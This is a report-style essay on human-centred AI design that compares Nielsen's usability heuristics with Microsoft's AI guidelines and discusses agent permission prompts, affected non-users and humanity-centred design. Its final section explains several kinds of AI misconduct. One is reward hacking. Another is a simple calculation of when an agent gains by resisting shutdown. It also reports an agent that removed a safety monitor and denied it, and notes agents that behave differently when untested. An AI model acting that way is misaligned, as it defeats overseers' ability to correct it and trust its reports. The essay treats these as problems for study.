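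Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic's figures suggest that people are already adapting, partly by checking fewer steps. Whether this is good depends on what replaces the checks. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no interface can shorten an overlong shift or supply expertise that a reviewer lacks.

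Passi and Singh also want employers to share the burden. They recommend deciding in advance who can stop an agent, inspect its records or demand that it repeat the work, and giving those people enough time to do so. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had no means to prevent.

### Moving control to goals, limits and later review

Defenders of human-centred AI can reply that control never required approving every step. Liu and Xu (2025) make this case in *Human-controllable AI*, using meaningful human control, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that people should set a system's goals and keep the final say over crucial choices, especially those that affect life or social justice. Within those limits, the AI's authority should depend on risk. It can handle routine data entry alone, suggest decisions under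 supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision when the risk is high.

Liu and Xu take two further conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's moral reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its effects and their own responsibility for them. A company that has an untrained employee press an "approve" button would fail the second condition unless someone else there met it.

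Programmers already work somewhat like this. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes handing an agent a limited task with a clear goal, constraints and a definition of "done". The programmer then relies on evidence the agent produces, such as passing automated tests, instead of watching each step.

There is some evidence that people exercise more control over plans than over individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the user will get. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the high rejection rate does not show that they notice dangers. A good plan can still lead to bad work, as the fruit fly example showed.

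Limits work even when nobody is paying attention. The pain pump prevents an overdose by blocking another dose for several minutes, however often the patient squeezes the trigger. A "sandbox" similarly confines an agent to a sealed-off part of a computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission requests by 84%.

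However, someone has to foresee the harm and set the limit correctly. The instructions for the model that sent a false tip to the police in 2026 banned several kinds of action but not submitting a form. The company may also set the limits instead of the user. Anthropic wrote the more than twenty blocking rules that come with auto mode. Users can customise them or turn the mode off, but many people never change default settings, so in practice some of their control passes to the company.

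Reviewing a system's actions afterwards works best when people can reverse the damage and the records are short enough to read. Reviewers also need to be able to judge the work, which gets harder as systems become more capable than the people checking them.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents take reversible actions freely and ask only about the few that people cannot undo. This follows from Horvitz's rule, since an irreversible mistake has a larger *L*. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. People would probably pay more attention to fewer requests, but this would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests would also have to be much easier to judge, and an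 automatic check would still have to catch most of what people miss.

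## How much of the guidance is older usability advice

The advice to let people undo what an AI agent does is much older than AI agents. In the 1990s the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen was already telling designers to give users a clearly marked "emergency exit". Designers have known for thirty years that software should show what it is doing, let people back out of mistakes and explain errors in plain words. Human-centred AI is therefore open to the criticism that technology firms neglected this advice when they added AI to their products, then wrote it down again with "AI" in the title. On this view, the label adds nothing to what designers know, but it lets companies take credit for rediscovering the advice and lets consultants sell it again.

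It is hard to find a named critic who directly accuses the Microsoft or Google guidelines of repeating older usability advice. The nearest academic argument is in *It AIn't Nuttin' New*, where Liikkanen (2019) argued that AI so far had "little specific impact on interaction design", though he was writing about how designers work rather than about guidelines. He also suspected that generative AI might never produce more than creative aids for designers, a prediction that now looks wrong.

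The rest of the criticism is milder and comes mostly from practitioners' commentary. Fülöp (2024), in *Assessing the 10 Usability Principles for AI Interfaces*, applied Nielsen's heuristics to five AI products and found ordinary faults, such as Gemini not showing when it had started or finished writing. She concluded that the heuristics still apply but need additions, including explainability and fairness. Bukengolts (2026), in *Eight Heuristics for Generative and Agentic AI Products*, writes that Nielsen's, Microsoft's and Google's guidance is "just not enough" by itself. Fülöp writes for a design agency and Bukengolts has his own list to promote, so both have some reason to find that the old advice needs updating.

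### Nielsen's ten heuristics

Nielsen and Rolf Molich drew up the first version of the heuristics in 1989 to grade students' exercises at the Technical University of Denmark. Nielsen (2024), in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, admits that it came from "sitting around a table and talking". For the 1994 version, he collected 249 usability problems from 11 professional projects and 101 usability principles from earlier research, and rated how well each principle explained each problem. He then used factor analysis, which groups items that vary together, to reduce the principles to a short list.

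The ten heuristics explained most but not all of the problems. Nielsen says the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, and the abstract of *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* (Nielsen, 1994) mentions nine. A reader of his 2024 article noticed that the missing one was "help and documentation". The middle column below summarises the current list from Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, and the right-hand column applies it to an email program without AI.

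| Heuristic | Advice to designers | In an ordinary email program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visibility of system status | Keep users informed of what is going on | "Sending" changes to "sent" |
| 2. Match between system and the real world | Use words that users know | A folder has the name "drafts", not "unsent objects" |
| 3. User control and freedom | Provide a clear way out of an unwanted state | The user can take a message back out of the bin |
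| 4. Consistency and standards | Make the same words and actions mean the same thing | "Archive" does the same thing on every screen |
| 5. Error prevention | Stop problems before they occur | The "send" button stays grey until there is an address |
| 6. Recognition rather than recall | Make options visible, so that users need not remember them | Saved addresses appear in a list |
| 7. Flexibility and efficiency of use | Offer shortcuts to experts | A key combination sends the message |
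| 8. Aesthetic and minimalist design | Leave out irrelevant information | The inbox hides technical routing data |
| 9. Help users recognise, diagnose and recover from errors | Explain the problem in plain language and suggest a solution | "This address has no @ sign" replaces an error code |
| 10. Help and documentation | Provide instructions where the design needs them | A help page explains how to create a folder |

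### Comparing the two lists

The next table compares each of Microsoft's 18 rules with the closest of Nielsen's ten heuristics. A rule is a restatement if an evaluator using Nielsen's list would have reported the same fault in ordinary software. It is an adaptation if Nielsen's list has the same aim but designers must achieve it differently with AI. It is new if none of the heuristics has that aim. The labels are this report's own judgement.

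| Microsoft rule | Nearest heuristic | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | 6, 10 | Restatement | Users of old command lines also had to guess which commands existed |
| 2. Make clear how well it can do it | None | New | No heuristic asks designers to state how often the software is wrong |
| 3. Time services based on context | None | New | The heuristics assume that the user starts each action |
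| 4. Show contextually relevant information | 8 | Adaptation | Software, not the designer, now estimates what is relevant |
| 5. Match relevant social norms | 2 | Adaptation | When software converses, tone matters as well as vocabulary |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | None | New | A filter can follow all ten and still bury mail from people with foreign names |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | 6, 7 | Restatement | Any feature needs a visible button or a shortcut |
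| 8. Support efficient dismissal | 3 | Restatement | This is the "emergency exit" |
| 9. Support efficient correction | 3, 9 | Restatement | An "edit" button works the same way whoever made the mistake |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | 5 | Adaptation | The software has to allow for its own uncertainty, not just for users' slips |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | 9 | Adaptation | AI mistakes rarely trigger an error message, so ordinary results need explaining |
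| 12. Remember recent interactions | 6 | Restatement | A list of recent destinations works like a list of recent files |
| 13. Learn from user behavior | None | New | The heuristics do not ask software to change with its user |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | 4 | Adaptation | Designers have to keep software consistent while it learns |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | None | New | Nielsen's "feedback" goes from the software to the user, not the other way |
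| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | 1 | Adaptation | Users need to know how a click will change later results |
| 17. Provide global controls | 3 | Adaptation | Users need a way out of lasting monitoring, not just out of one screen |
| 18. Notify users about changes | 1 | Restatement | Companies announced new versions long before AI |

By this count, six rules are restatements, seven are adaptations and five are new. The criticism is right about the basic controls for calling up, dismissing and correcting a feature, but wrong about error rates, bias and learning. The six restatements are slightly embarrassing for Microsoft, because its team had tried to remove advice that was not specific to AI.

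Google's guidebook would probably look newer by the same test, since none of Nielsen's heuristics covers collecting and evaluating training data. But the data chapter was the one product designers hardly used. Some later lists move further away from interface design. *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction* takes its newest principles from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for how their models should behave, such as the rule that a model should be honest about what it is.

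### Disputed cases

Rule 13, on learning from the user's behaviour, is the least clearly new of the five new rules. Fülöp treats personalisation as an extension of heuristic 7, on flexibility. In 1993, Nielsen proposed "noncommand" interfaces, which respond to things people would do anyway, as when a car unlocks because its driver pulls the handle. In *UX Roundup* (September 2026), he presents AI that learns from people's corrections as a step towards that idea. Maes's software agents also learned their users' habits in the 1990s. In the table, a rule counts as "new" if it is missing from Nielsen's ten, even if others proposed it before Microsoft.

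Whatever its origin, the rule seems worth having. Nielsen describes an experiment in which 30 people wrote research abstracts or made charts with an AI, in 20 sessions each. One version of the AI turned their messages, edits and other corrections into notes and instructions for later sessions. Its charts went from meeting 77% of the grading criteria to 87%. The groups were small, so these figures are rough. Nielsen also warns that people sometimes choose an option only because the alternative is too difficult, so software that learns from behaviour may wrongly treat that choice as a preference.

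Rule 2 is hard to classify. In the forum discussion *Do Nielsen's heuristics still matter for AI experiences?*, the designer Menno Crammer argues that the "status" of an AI system should mean how confident it is and why. On that definition, rule 2 merely adapts heuristic 1. But confidence in one answer is different from how often the system fails overall, which users need to know before deciding whether to rely on it at all.

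Other evaluators might count more of Microsoft's rules as new. Fülöp lists explainability as a possible new heuristic, which would make rule 11 new. Nielsen's wording on consistency does not mention software that changes by itself, which could make rule 14 new. Depending on these four decisions, between three and seven of the rules are new.

### Microsoft's own account

Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on earlier work. They call the result "18 AI usability guidelines" and note that eight of the 18 match principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. They modelled their tests on heuristic evaluation, which Nielsen and Molich published in 1990, and followed Nielsen's recommendation of two or three evaluators for each product.

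The match with Horvitz shows that much of the list is old, but not that it is general usability advice. Horvitz was writing about software that guesses what its user wants, and the Microsoft team was working on the same problem twenty years later.

The choice of test also supports the critics. The team left out advice on caution and on weighing drawbacks against benefits because evaluators can judge only what is on the screen. These are among the most distinctive questions about AI, so leaving them out made the list more like Nielsen's than it needed to be.

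### What AI changes

Amershi and colleagues' main reply to the criticism is that AI makes some older rules hard to follow. A phone keyboard may suggest different words after an update, and two people may get different results from the same search. A system may also react to lighting or background noise that its user hasn't noticed. These behaviours conflict with the rule on consistency, and frequent mistakes make the rule on preventing errors difficult to follow.

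This explains why designers need more help, but it doesn't make the older rules wrong, because people still want software to behave predictably. Crammer also thinks consistency is the first heuristic to break, but still suggests keeping other things consistent when the answers vary, such as the system's manner of communicating with its user and how honestly it presents the limits of its knowledge.

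*Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason for treating AI separately. It identifies two sources of difficulty, uncertainty about what the AI can do and the complexity of its output. The email filter's output is simple. It either moves a message up or doesn't, so a designer can sketch both screens in advance, but nobody can sketch every answer a chatbot might give. The paper sorts AI systems into four levels, each with its own design problems, so AI products are not all equally hard to design.

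*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) builds on this work. It warns that splitting a software project into separate concerns, which is efficient in ordinary development, may fail with AI because the output varies and is hard to match to what users expect. These are good arguments about how teams should work, but they do less to defend the 18 rules, which evaluators apply to an existing product.

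Nielsen himself makes the boldest claim of novelty. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the history of interfaces into three periods. In the first, people handed over a whole batch of instructions, often on punched cards, and collected the results the next morning. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and could see the result before giving the next. With generative AI, they state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the software. Nielsen asked an image generator for a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit and got four pictures in a few seconds. The same job would have taken hundreds of commands in the Photoshop of 2021. But he didn't like the space suits and thought such tools gave people poor ways to refine a result.

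Giving a computer a goal is less new than Nielsen suggests, since people already did this with Maes's agent Kasbah in 1997. But Kasbah handled only one kind of task, and people can now ask a computer for almost anything.

In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen argues that his own heuristics remain valid but need a new interpretation. The first heuristic once required designers to show progress through steps the user had chosen, but with an agent, he thinks they should show how the system has interpreted the user's request, what it is doing and what it will do next. User control used to mean "undo" and "cancel", but now has to include interrupting a plan and reversing changes across several systems, which is difficult once an agent has booked a ticket. Designers used to prevent some errors by disabling buttons, whereas an agent has to prevent them by asking the right question, such as whether "plan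 my Chicago trip" includes permission to buy the tickets.

Heuristics interpreted this broadly are hard to prove outdated. An evaluator can apply "visibility of system status" both when looking for a progress bar and when checking whether an agent has understood a request, though these are very different tasks. Nielsen also has an obvious attachment to the list that carries his name. Still, he concedes that the ten heuristics were based on a person moving through an interface one step at a time, which helps to explain why none of them corresponds to rule 3, on when software should act.

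Reinterpreting a rule also takes more knowledge than applying it. *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2026) argues that universities should teach human-computer interaction as an applied science as well as a craft, because designers who rely on instinct may do worse work on complex problems with AI. A designer who has only memorised the heuristics would struggle to make the changes Nielsen describes.

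### Whether old advice is bad advice

The 18 rules could still be good even if all of them were old. Nielsen's own list largely restated earlier principles. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, said that their nine principles roughly matched ones that interface designers already recognised. Nielsen's 1994 sources included the design principles for the Xerox Star and the Apple Macintosh. He added a list short enough to remember and some evidence about which principles explained the most problems.

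Old advice also remains useful as long as products ignore it. One participant in the 2019 study called up a voice assistant and got no indication of what it could do, a problem that visible menus solved decades ago. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) describes Nielsen's heuristics as still "very applicable". Some of the frustrations it reports with repeated use of generative AI have little to do with AI, such as logging in, choosing between subscriptions, and seeing messages about usage limits.

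Companies still use the old method too. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) combines Nielsen's approach with problems specific to AI to produce 11 heuristics, including consistency and clear wording. eBay staff used these to rate four of the company's own AI features and eight other products.

A fair comparison would give one group of evaluators Nielsen's list and another group Microsoft's, then check which group found more of the problems that real users have. *Establishing Heuristics for Improving the Usability of GUI Machine Learning Tools* (2024) makes a related comparison for software that beginners use to build models. It proposes 14 heuristics and concludes that they suit this software better than Nielsen's. On a standard usability questionnaire, the existing tool Weka scored 49 and a prototype that followed the new heuristics scored about 75. The improvement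 is large, but it may have other causes, and designers who followed Nielsen's list might also have improved on Weka.

Some old usability habits do become harmful with AI. Experts have long tried to help people finish faster, and Nielsen's heuristics on shortcuts and minimal screens encourage this. Nielsen now recommends slowing people down before an agent does anything important. If the agent proposes to move $500, for example, the user might have to approve the payment separately and wait through a three-second countdown. The experiment with meal photographs suggests that such delays also lead people to reject more good advice.

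Designers may also have to consider a new kind of user, AI agents that operate software through the same screens as people. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) finds that several of Nielsen's heuristics help these agents too, but that others can hinder them. People cope well with visual metaphors, hints and several routes to the same result, whereas agents need explicit signals they can act on directly.

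A better reason to worry about the restated rules is that they are the easy ones to follow. In the 2019 study, products often broke rule 2, on making clear how well the system works. Rules 3 and 6, on timing and bias, were among those that participants most often judged irrelevant to the product they were evaluating. Several said rule 3 did not apply because the product acted only when asked, which is much less true of today's agents. A team short of time could satisfy several rules by adding an "edit" button and an "off" switch, and never work out how often its product is wrong.

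### The CHI 2026 panel

The oldest part of human-centred design is studying and testing with users, and AI may now be replacing some of that work. Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) raised this in their outline for *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, a panel that April in Barcelona at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI). They write that the aim in the early 2020s was to make AI more human-centred, but the balance is now shifting towards AI doing the work of HCI. They say it can simulate users, invent data, analyse interviews, design websites and write an impressive paper for the conference.

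More than 400 qualitative researchers signed an open letter against using generative AI for reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers interpret patterns in material such as interviews. They argued that finding meaning is a human practice. Susanne Friese replied that nobody was proposing to replace the researcher, and compared the letter to rejecting highlighters because they can't interpret a text. Her reply is reasonable if researchers still read the interviews themselves, but generative AI makes it easy to skip that reading.

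The panel's other examples go beyond using AI for analysis. A company called Synthetic Users offers user research without users, by interviewing "human-like AI participants". Designers also use AI to generate personas (descriptions of typical users), but it may be unclear whom these represent, and they may leave out real groups of people. Even researchers who recruit real people online can't be sure of getting human answers, because many participants use AI to fill in surveys.

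Rogers and colleagues wrote the outline to provoke discussion, and they ask whether the field should embrace or resist these changes but do not answer. Simulated users could be a cheap way to find obvious faults before a test with real people, much as heuristic evaluation is. Simulated users are a poor substitute for visits like those to the eye clinics in Thailand, because they cannot report local conditions that nobody has recorded.

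## What the movement leaves out

Designers who study real people usually study the ones who will use the product. In the Thai eye clinics, only the nurses used Google's system, but when it rejected a photograph, the patient had to make a journey while the nurse lost a few minutes. The researchers noticed this because nurses and patients were in the same building, but many people affected by an AI system are far from where it is used.

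### People who never touch the product

Suppose a recruiter uses AI to rank job applications. The software could follow most of Microsoft's 18 rules. For example, it could show the recruiter how often it is wrong, give a reason for each ranking and let the recruiter change the order. Applicants would see none of this, and only Rule 6, on social biases, clearly protects them. An evaluator could not tell from a single ranking whether the software had broken that rule.

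The recruiter's feedback will not fix the problem either, because the company finds out how well applicants do the job only if it hires them. If the software undervalues people who took several years off to care for a child, the company will hire hardly any of them and see hardly any evidence of the mistake, so the recruiter may be perfectly happy with the software.

The movement promises to strengthen people, not replace them, but designers cannot build that promise into a product. Suppose 100 support staff each answer 40 questions a day, and an AI that drafts replies lets each of them answer 50. If customers keep sending 4,000 questions a day, the company needs only 80 staff, or it could keep all 100 and shorten their working day by a fifth. If faster service brings in 5,000 questions, it needs all 100 working full days. The software is identical in all three cases and would get the same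 score in a usability test. A survey of users a year later might also find them faster and more satisfied, but it would leave out anyone whose job had been cut.

The people who label training data are even further from the finished product. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* recounts that OpenAI relied partly on outsourced workers in Kenya to label examples of toxic language for a tool that detects harmful text from ChatGPT. The workers read such text so that ChatGPT's users would see less of it. Designers could treat the labellers as users too, since they work with labelling software all day, but better software would not settle what the company pays them or how much disturbing material they have to read.

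The same paper explains these gaps by arguing that "human-centred" has in practice come to mean studying individual users through usability tests and ratings. It compares collecting their feedback to farming. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in economics, law and education, probe the model over six months, but the paper finds that the company's documentation gave far less attention to effects on society than to engineering fixes that improved the model for individual users.

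The paper proposes "social-centred" AI, which would also study groups and institutions, over longer periods and with methods such as ethnography (observing people closely in their ordinary surroundings). It applies the idea to "disruptive events", in which an institution's usual way of handling a problem stops working because of a new system. For example, before ChatGPT, teachers could treat a fluent essay as reasonable evidence that the student could write. Researchers would now need to ask which students know how to use ChatGPT well, which ones teachers catch using it, and how teachers with little technical knowledge cope. The paper also rejects combining benefits and harms into one net figure, because that hides who gains and who loses.

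This criticism is stronger against the movement's methods than against its ideas. Riedl's definition of human-centred AI already includes people near the system who do not operate it, and the paper acknowledges that designers in the 1990s developed "value-sensitive design" partly to consider people affected indirectly. The proposed remedy is also slow, because changes to schools or courts may take years to show up, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

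Another remedy is to involve the affected people in the design. Their participation is token if they cannot change anything that matters to them. A company might invite ten support workers to comment on the drafting tool after it has decided how many of them to dismiss, and their comments could improve the tool considerably without affecting that decision. The nurses in Thailand had more influence, since what they told the researchers helped change how clinics used Google's system. But the researchers consulted them only after Google had built the model.

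James Landay of Stanford HAI answers the charge that human-centred AI stops at the user by arguing that it must be centred on users, communities and society together. With the recruiting software, the user is the recruiter, the community includes the applicants, and society has an interest in whether whole groups of people find it harder to get work. This definition includes the missing people, but it doesn't tell a team what to do when the interests of these groups conflict. The recruiter wants a shortlist quickly and the applicants want reasons for their rejection, but writing those reasons takes time, and detailed ones may help later applicants to game the ranking. The recruiter's employer is paying for the software, so the recruiter is likely to win such disputes unless someone has the job of representing everyone else.

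Shneiderman's governance proposals are more practical because they give particular people something to do. He calls for audit trails, which work like an aircraft's flight recorder, and a culture of reporting failures. He also wants development teams to test for bias and managers to set up internal review boards. The outside checks he proposes would help the applicant in 212th place. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and compare their rankings, which no applicant could do alone.

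However, these proposals are mostly designed to catch system failures. If 20 support workers lose their jobs because the drafting tool works as intended, the audit trail will show nothing wrong. Those workers need protections that better software can't provide, such as a redundancy agreement or a union with a say in how the company uses the tool.

### Which human is at the centre

Anyone who objects to human-centred AI risks sounding as if they prefer machines, which makes the term easy for companies to adopt, as critics of reputation management have noticed. The main philosophical objection to the word "human" draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Order of Things*, he argued that "man" is a recent idea that might one day vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". He meant that scholars began to study human beings as a special kind of object around the end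 of the eighteenth century, through sciences of life, labour and language, and that people in another age might understand themselves differently.

If the meaning of "human" changes, a team that puts the human at the centre has to choose a meaning, and it may choose one based on people like its own members. The same applies to "human values", the attribute that respondents in Pyae's survey rated highest. People can easily agree on the phrase because it doesn't name any values. People in different countries and periods have disagreed about values, and those who declared their own more human than other people's have often used that claim to justify treating others badly.

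Foucault's approach also casts doubt on the movement's account of its opponents. Shneiderman has called for a "second Copernican revolution" that would put people, instead of algorithms, at the centre of AI. The comparison is odd, because Copernicus is famous for showing that humanity is not at the centre. It also suggests that somebody is building AI for the benefit of algorithms, when developers build it for customers, employers or out of scientific curiosity. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but not to the working meaning of the term, which is to begin with a need instead of a technology. The designer whose projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning" had colleagues who were ignoring this advice, though presumably not out of hostility to people.

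Much of the literature also makes the less defensible assumption that a person combined with AI is the ideal, so people who cannot or will not use AI may come to count for less. At its most extreme, this worry recalls how societies have treated groups they regarded as less than human. Everyday tools such as email filters are far from that extreme, but the worry also applies to ordinary work. Once a drafting tool sets the pace at 50 questions a day, a support worker who prefers to write her own replies and answers 40 will look like a poor performer.

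Some advocates also write as though AI's spread were both inevitable and a form of progress, which leaves only the question of how to design it well. But societies have sometimes chosen to restrict a technology, as they did with the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These examples show that refusing a technology is possible, though not that anyone should restrict a particular AI product.

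Finally, the movement expects more human control to reduce harmful bias, although bias usually enters an AI system through the people who produce the data, design the software and interpret the results. Human review can still help, because the people who check for bias need not be the ones who introduced it, just as a proofreader can catch another person's mistakes. But "a human in the loop" is too vague to be much of a safeguard, because that person may have the same bias as the system. A recruiter reviewing a software-generated ranking of applicants, for example, may also undervalue those who have taken career breaks.

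Some harm also comes from the sorting itself. An applicant who objects to being reduced to a number will not feel better because a person checked it. Better oversight cannot remove this harm, though Foucault offers little help to a company that must still choose among 300 applicants for one job.

### From human-centred to humanity-centred design

Don Norman, a leading promoter of human-centred design, also concluded that it is too narrow. In his 2023 book *Design for a Better World*, he argues for "humanity-centred" design. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, sets Norman's principles for the two approaches side by side. The table below gives shortened versions.

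| Human-centred design | Humanity-centred design |
|---|---|
| Solve the underlying problem, not the symptom | The same |
| Focus on people | Focus on people, other living things and the physical environment |
| Consider how the parts of a system affect one another | Do so over the long term, since some of the worst damage appears only after decades |
| Keep testing and refining the design with the people it is for | Test its effects on ecosystems too |
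| No equivalent | Design with the community, and support designs that the community makes itself |

Norman's broader principles would require a team building the recruiting software to consider rejected applicants and the electricity the model uses. Under the last principle, professional designers would help a community address its own concerns instead of arriving with a solution.

Gorichanaz sympathises with the reasons for this change. He notes that human-centred design dominates design education but people do not always follow it in practice. In the first half of 2023, technology firms hurried to add generative AI to their products, and new companies in the field raised $14.1 billion, more than in all of 2022. He calls this rush technology-driven design. He also reports the criticism that even well-executed human-centred design tends to serve what people want to buy now, to the detriment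 of their longer-term interests and of other species.

Still, Gorichanaz argues that the new idea promises too much. It is meant to serve all of humanity, but Norman also says that local solutions are better than universal ones. Its language suggests sweeping change, although Norman favours small steps. Gorichanaz accepts that many small, flexible projects could add up to a large change, so this tension may not be serious. He is more worried about the focus on the distant future, because people alive today have real problems, while future people are hypothetical.

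Gorichanaz's sharpest objection concerns participation. Animals and future generations cannot come to a workshop, so someone has to speak for them, probably inaccurately. Even if they could all speak, no designer could reconcile billions of views in one product. Gorichanaz sees a risk of hubris, which he compares to the world-saving ambitions of technology billionaires. He prefers the approach of the architect Christopher Alexander, whose plan for the University of Oregon's campus let it grow piece by piece instead of fixing its final form in advance.

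The objection works against a literal reading of "humanity", but Norman asks designers to work with communities "as much as possible", a more modest request. Gorichanaz replies that including fewer participants just takes designers back to human-centred design, but this isn't quite right. If a company asked a dozen rejected applicants to examine its recruiting software, it would be consulting very few people, none of them users of the software. That would be new for most product teams without being hubristic.

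Working piece by piece also suits some AI decisions better than others. A team can adjust the recruiting software every week and see the effects, but a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot take it back if problems appear later.

### What a model learns to pursue

Some of the decisions that matter most come before there is a product to design. Developers decide what to train a model to pursue and how capable to make it, and someone decides whether to build it at all. Google's guidebook does touch on these decisions when it asks teams what would happen to society if the system's objective were perfectly optimised.

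The most useful question in the guidebook may be what would happen if a system met its objective perfectly, and it takes little effort to ask. Suppose a video app trains its recommender to maximise the minutes people spend watching. Perfect success would mean that people never turn it off. By thinking this through, the team can see that its objective leaves out sleep, and can choose a better one before anyone designs the interface.

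But the question assumes that the system will pursue the objective its developers chose. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, do not assume this. They distinguish between choosing the wrong objective and choosing a good one that the model does not learn. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want.

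A model can learn, for example, to write programs that pass their tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time and the trick passes 95% of the time, training will strengthen the trick. The guidebook's question would not have revealed this, because a world full of working programs sounds fine. Reward hacking can also be hard to see during training. In Google's own experiment, the model wrote less about shortcuts while signs of them in its solutions increased.

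Alignment researchers also study systems that resist correction. Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if people stop it first, and the chance that they will stop it is *q*. If the system can reliably prevent this, but doing so lowers its score by *c*, then its expected score is 1 − *q* if it doesn't interfere and 1 − *c* if it does. Interfering scores better whenever *q* is greater than *c*. This is true even if the system has no fear of death or dislike of people, and even if its task is as harmless as fetching a prescription. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when this means failing at its task.

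Evaluators can't use interface rules to tell whether a system is corrigible. Microsoft's rule 17 calls for global controls, so an evaluator might click the "off" switch and see the software stop. This shows that the switch works, but not what an agent with access to the computer's settings would do if it predicted that someone was about to click it.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Someone who checked the agent's work by reading its own account would have found only the denial.

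Watching the agent for longer helps only if the bad behaviour occurs during the test. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator who watches 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the agent misbehaves only when it has worked out that nobody is testing it, the evaluator will never see it in any number of tests. Alignment researchers therefore examine things that users do not see, such as the rewards in training, the numbers inside the model and complete records of its actions. Shneiderman's audit trails would help, and could have exposed the removal of the monitor if the agent could not also edit the trail. However, they record what a system did, and people must still infer what it was pursuing.

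The two fields overlap more than this contrast suggests. OpenAI let ChatGPT's users rate its answers with a thumbs up or down. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, OpenAI combined feedback on false answers with other data to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The rating button looks like an example of rule 15, on encouraging feedback, but it also helps determine what the next model is trained to do. If people approve of persuasive mistakes, as many did in the experiments on trust, a model trained on their ratings may learn to be persuasive. Designers know much about how to get people to check an answer before judging it, and alignment researchers need that knowledge whenever they rely on human ratings.

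### Two rulebooks for models

In autumn 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI each published a document that deals directly with a model's behaviour, whatever product it appears in. Microsoft released its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft sets limits only on the behaviour of models that Microsoft develops itself. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sees it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

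THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This addresses the calculation about resisting correction, because a model that followed the code would not put finishing the task above everything else. The code would also rule out much of the "persistence" that Anthropic found in its Claude models. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

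OpenAI's Model Spec has existed since 2024. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI defines human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also by OpenAI, explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

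OpenAI's Model Spec also requires corrigibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that GPT must support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. It must also report any sign that it is misaligned, and must not bypass a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

OpenAI also tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects. The false tip about a murder in Philadelphia, which one of Anthropic's models sent while inventing example tasks, suggests that he is right to ask, because sending the tip was arguably the direct effect of submitting the form.

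Judging by these accounts, Microsoft's code is firmest about when a model must stop, while OpenAI has added a great deal about working out what people want. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who is about to send an angry email. GPT can point out that the user may regret it, but must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This is good advice. In the terms of the 1997 debate, it lets software use as much knowledge of its user as Maes hoped, while leaving the decision to the user, as Shneiderman wanted.

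Mowshowitz considers the new Spec broadly similar to the old one, which he thought was solid. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI's list of risks no longer separates misaligned goals from mistakes in carrying out a task. The distinction matters because better checking can address accidents, such as booking the wrong flight, but an agent that removes its monitor may also undermine the checks.

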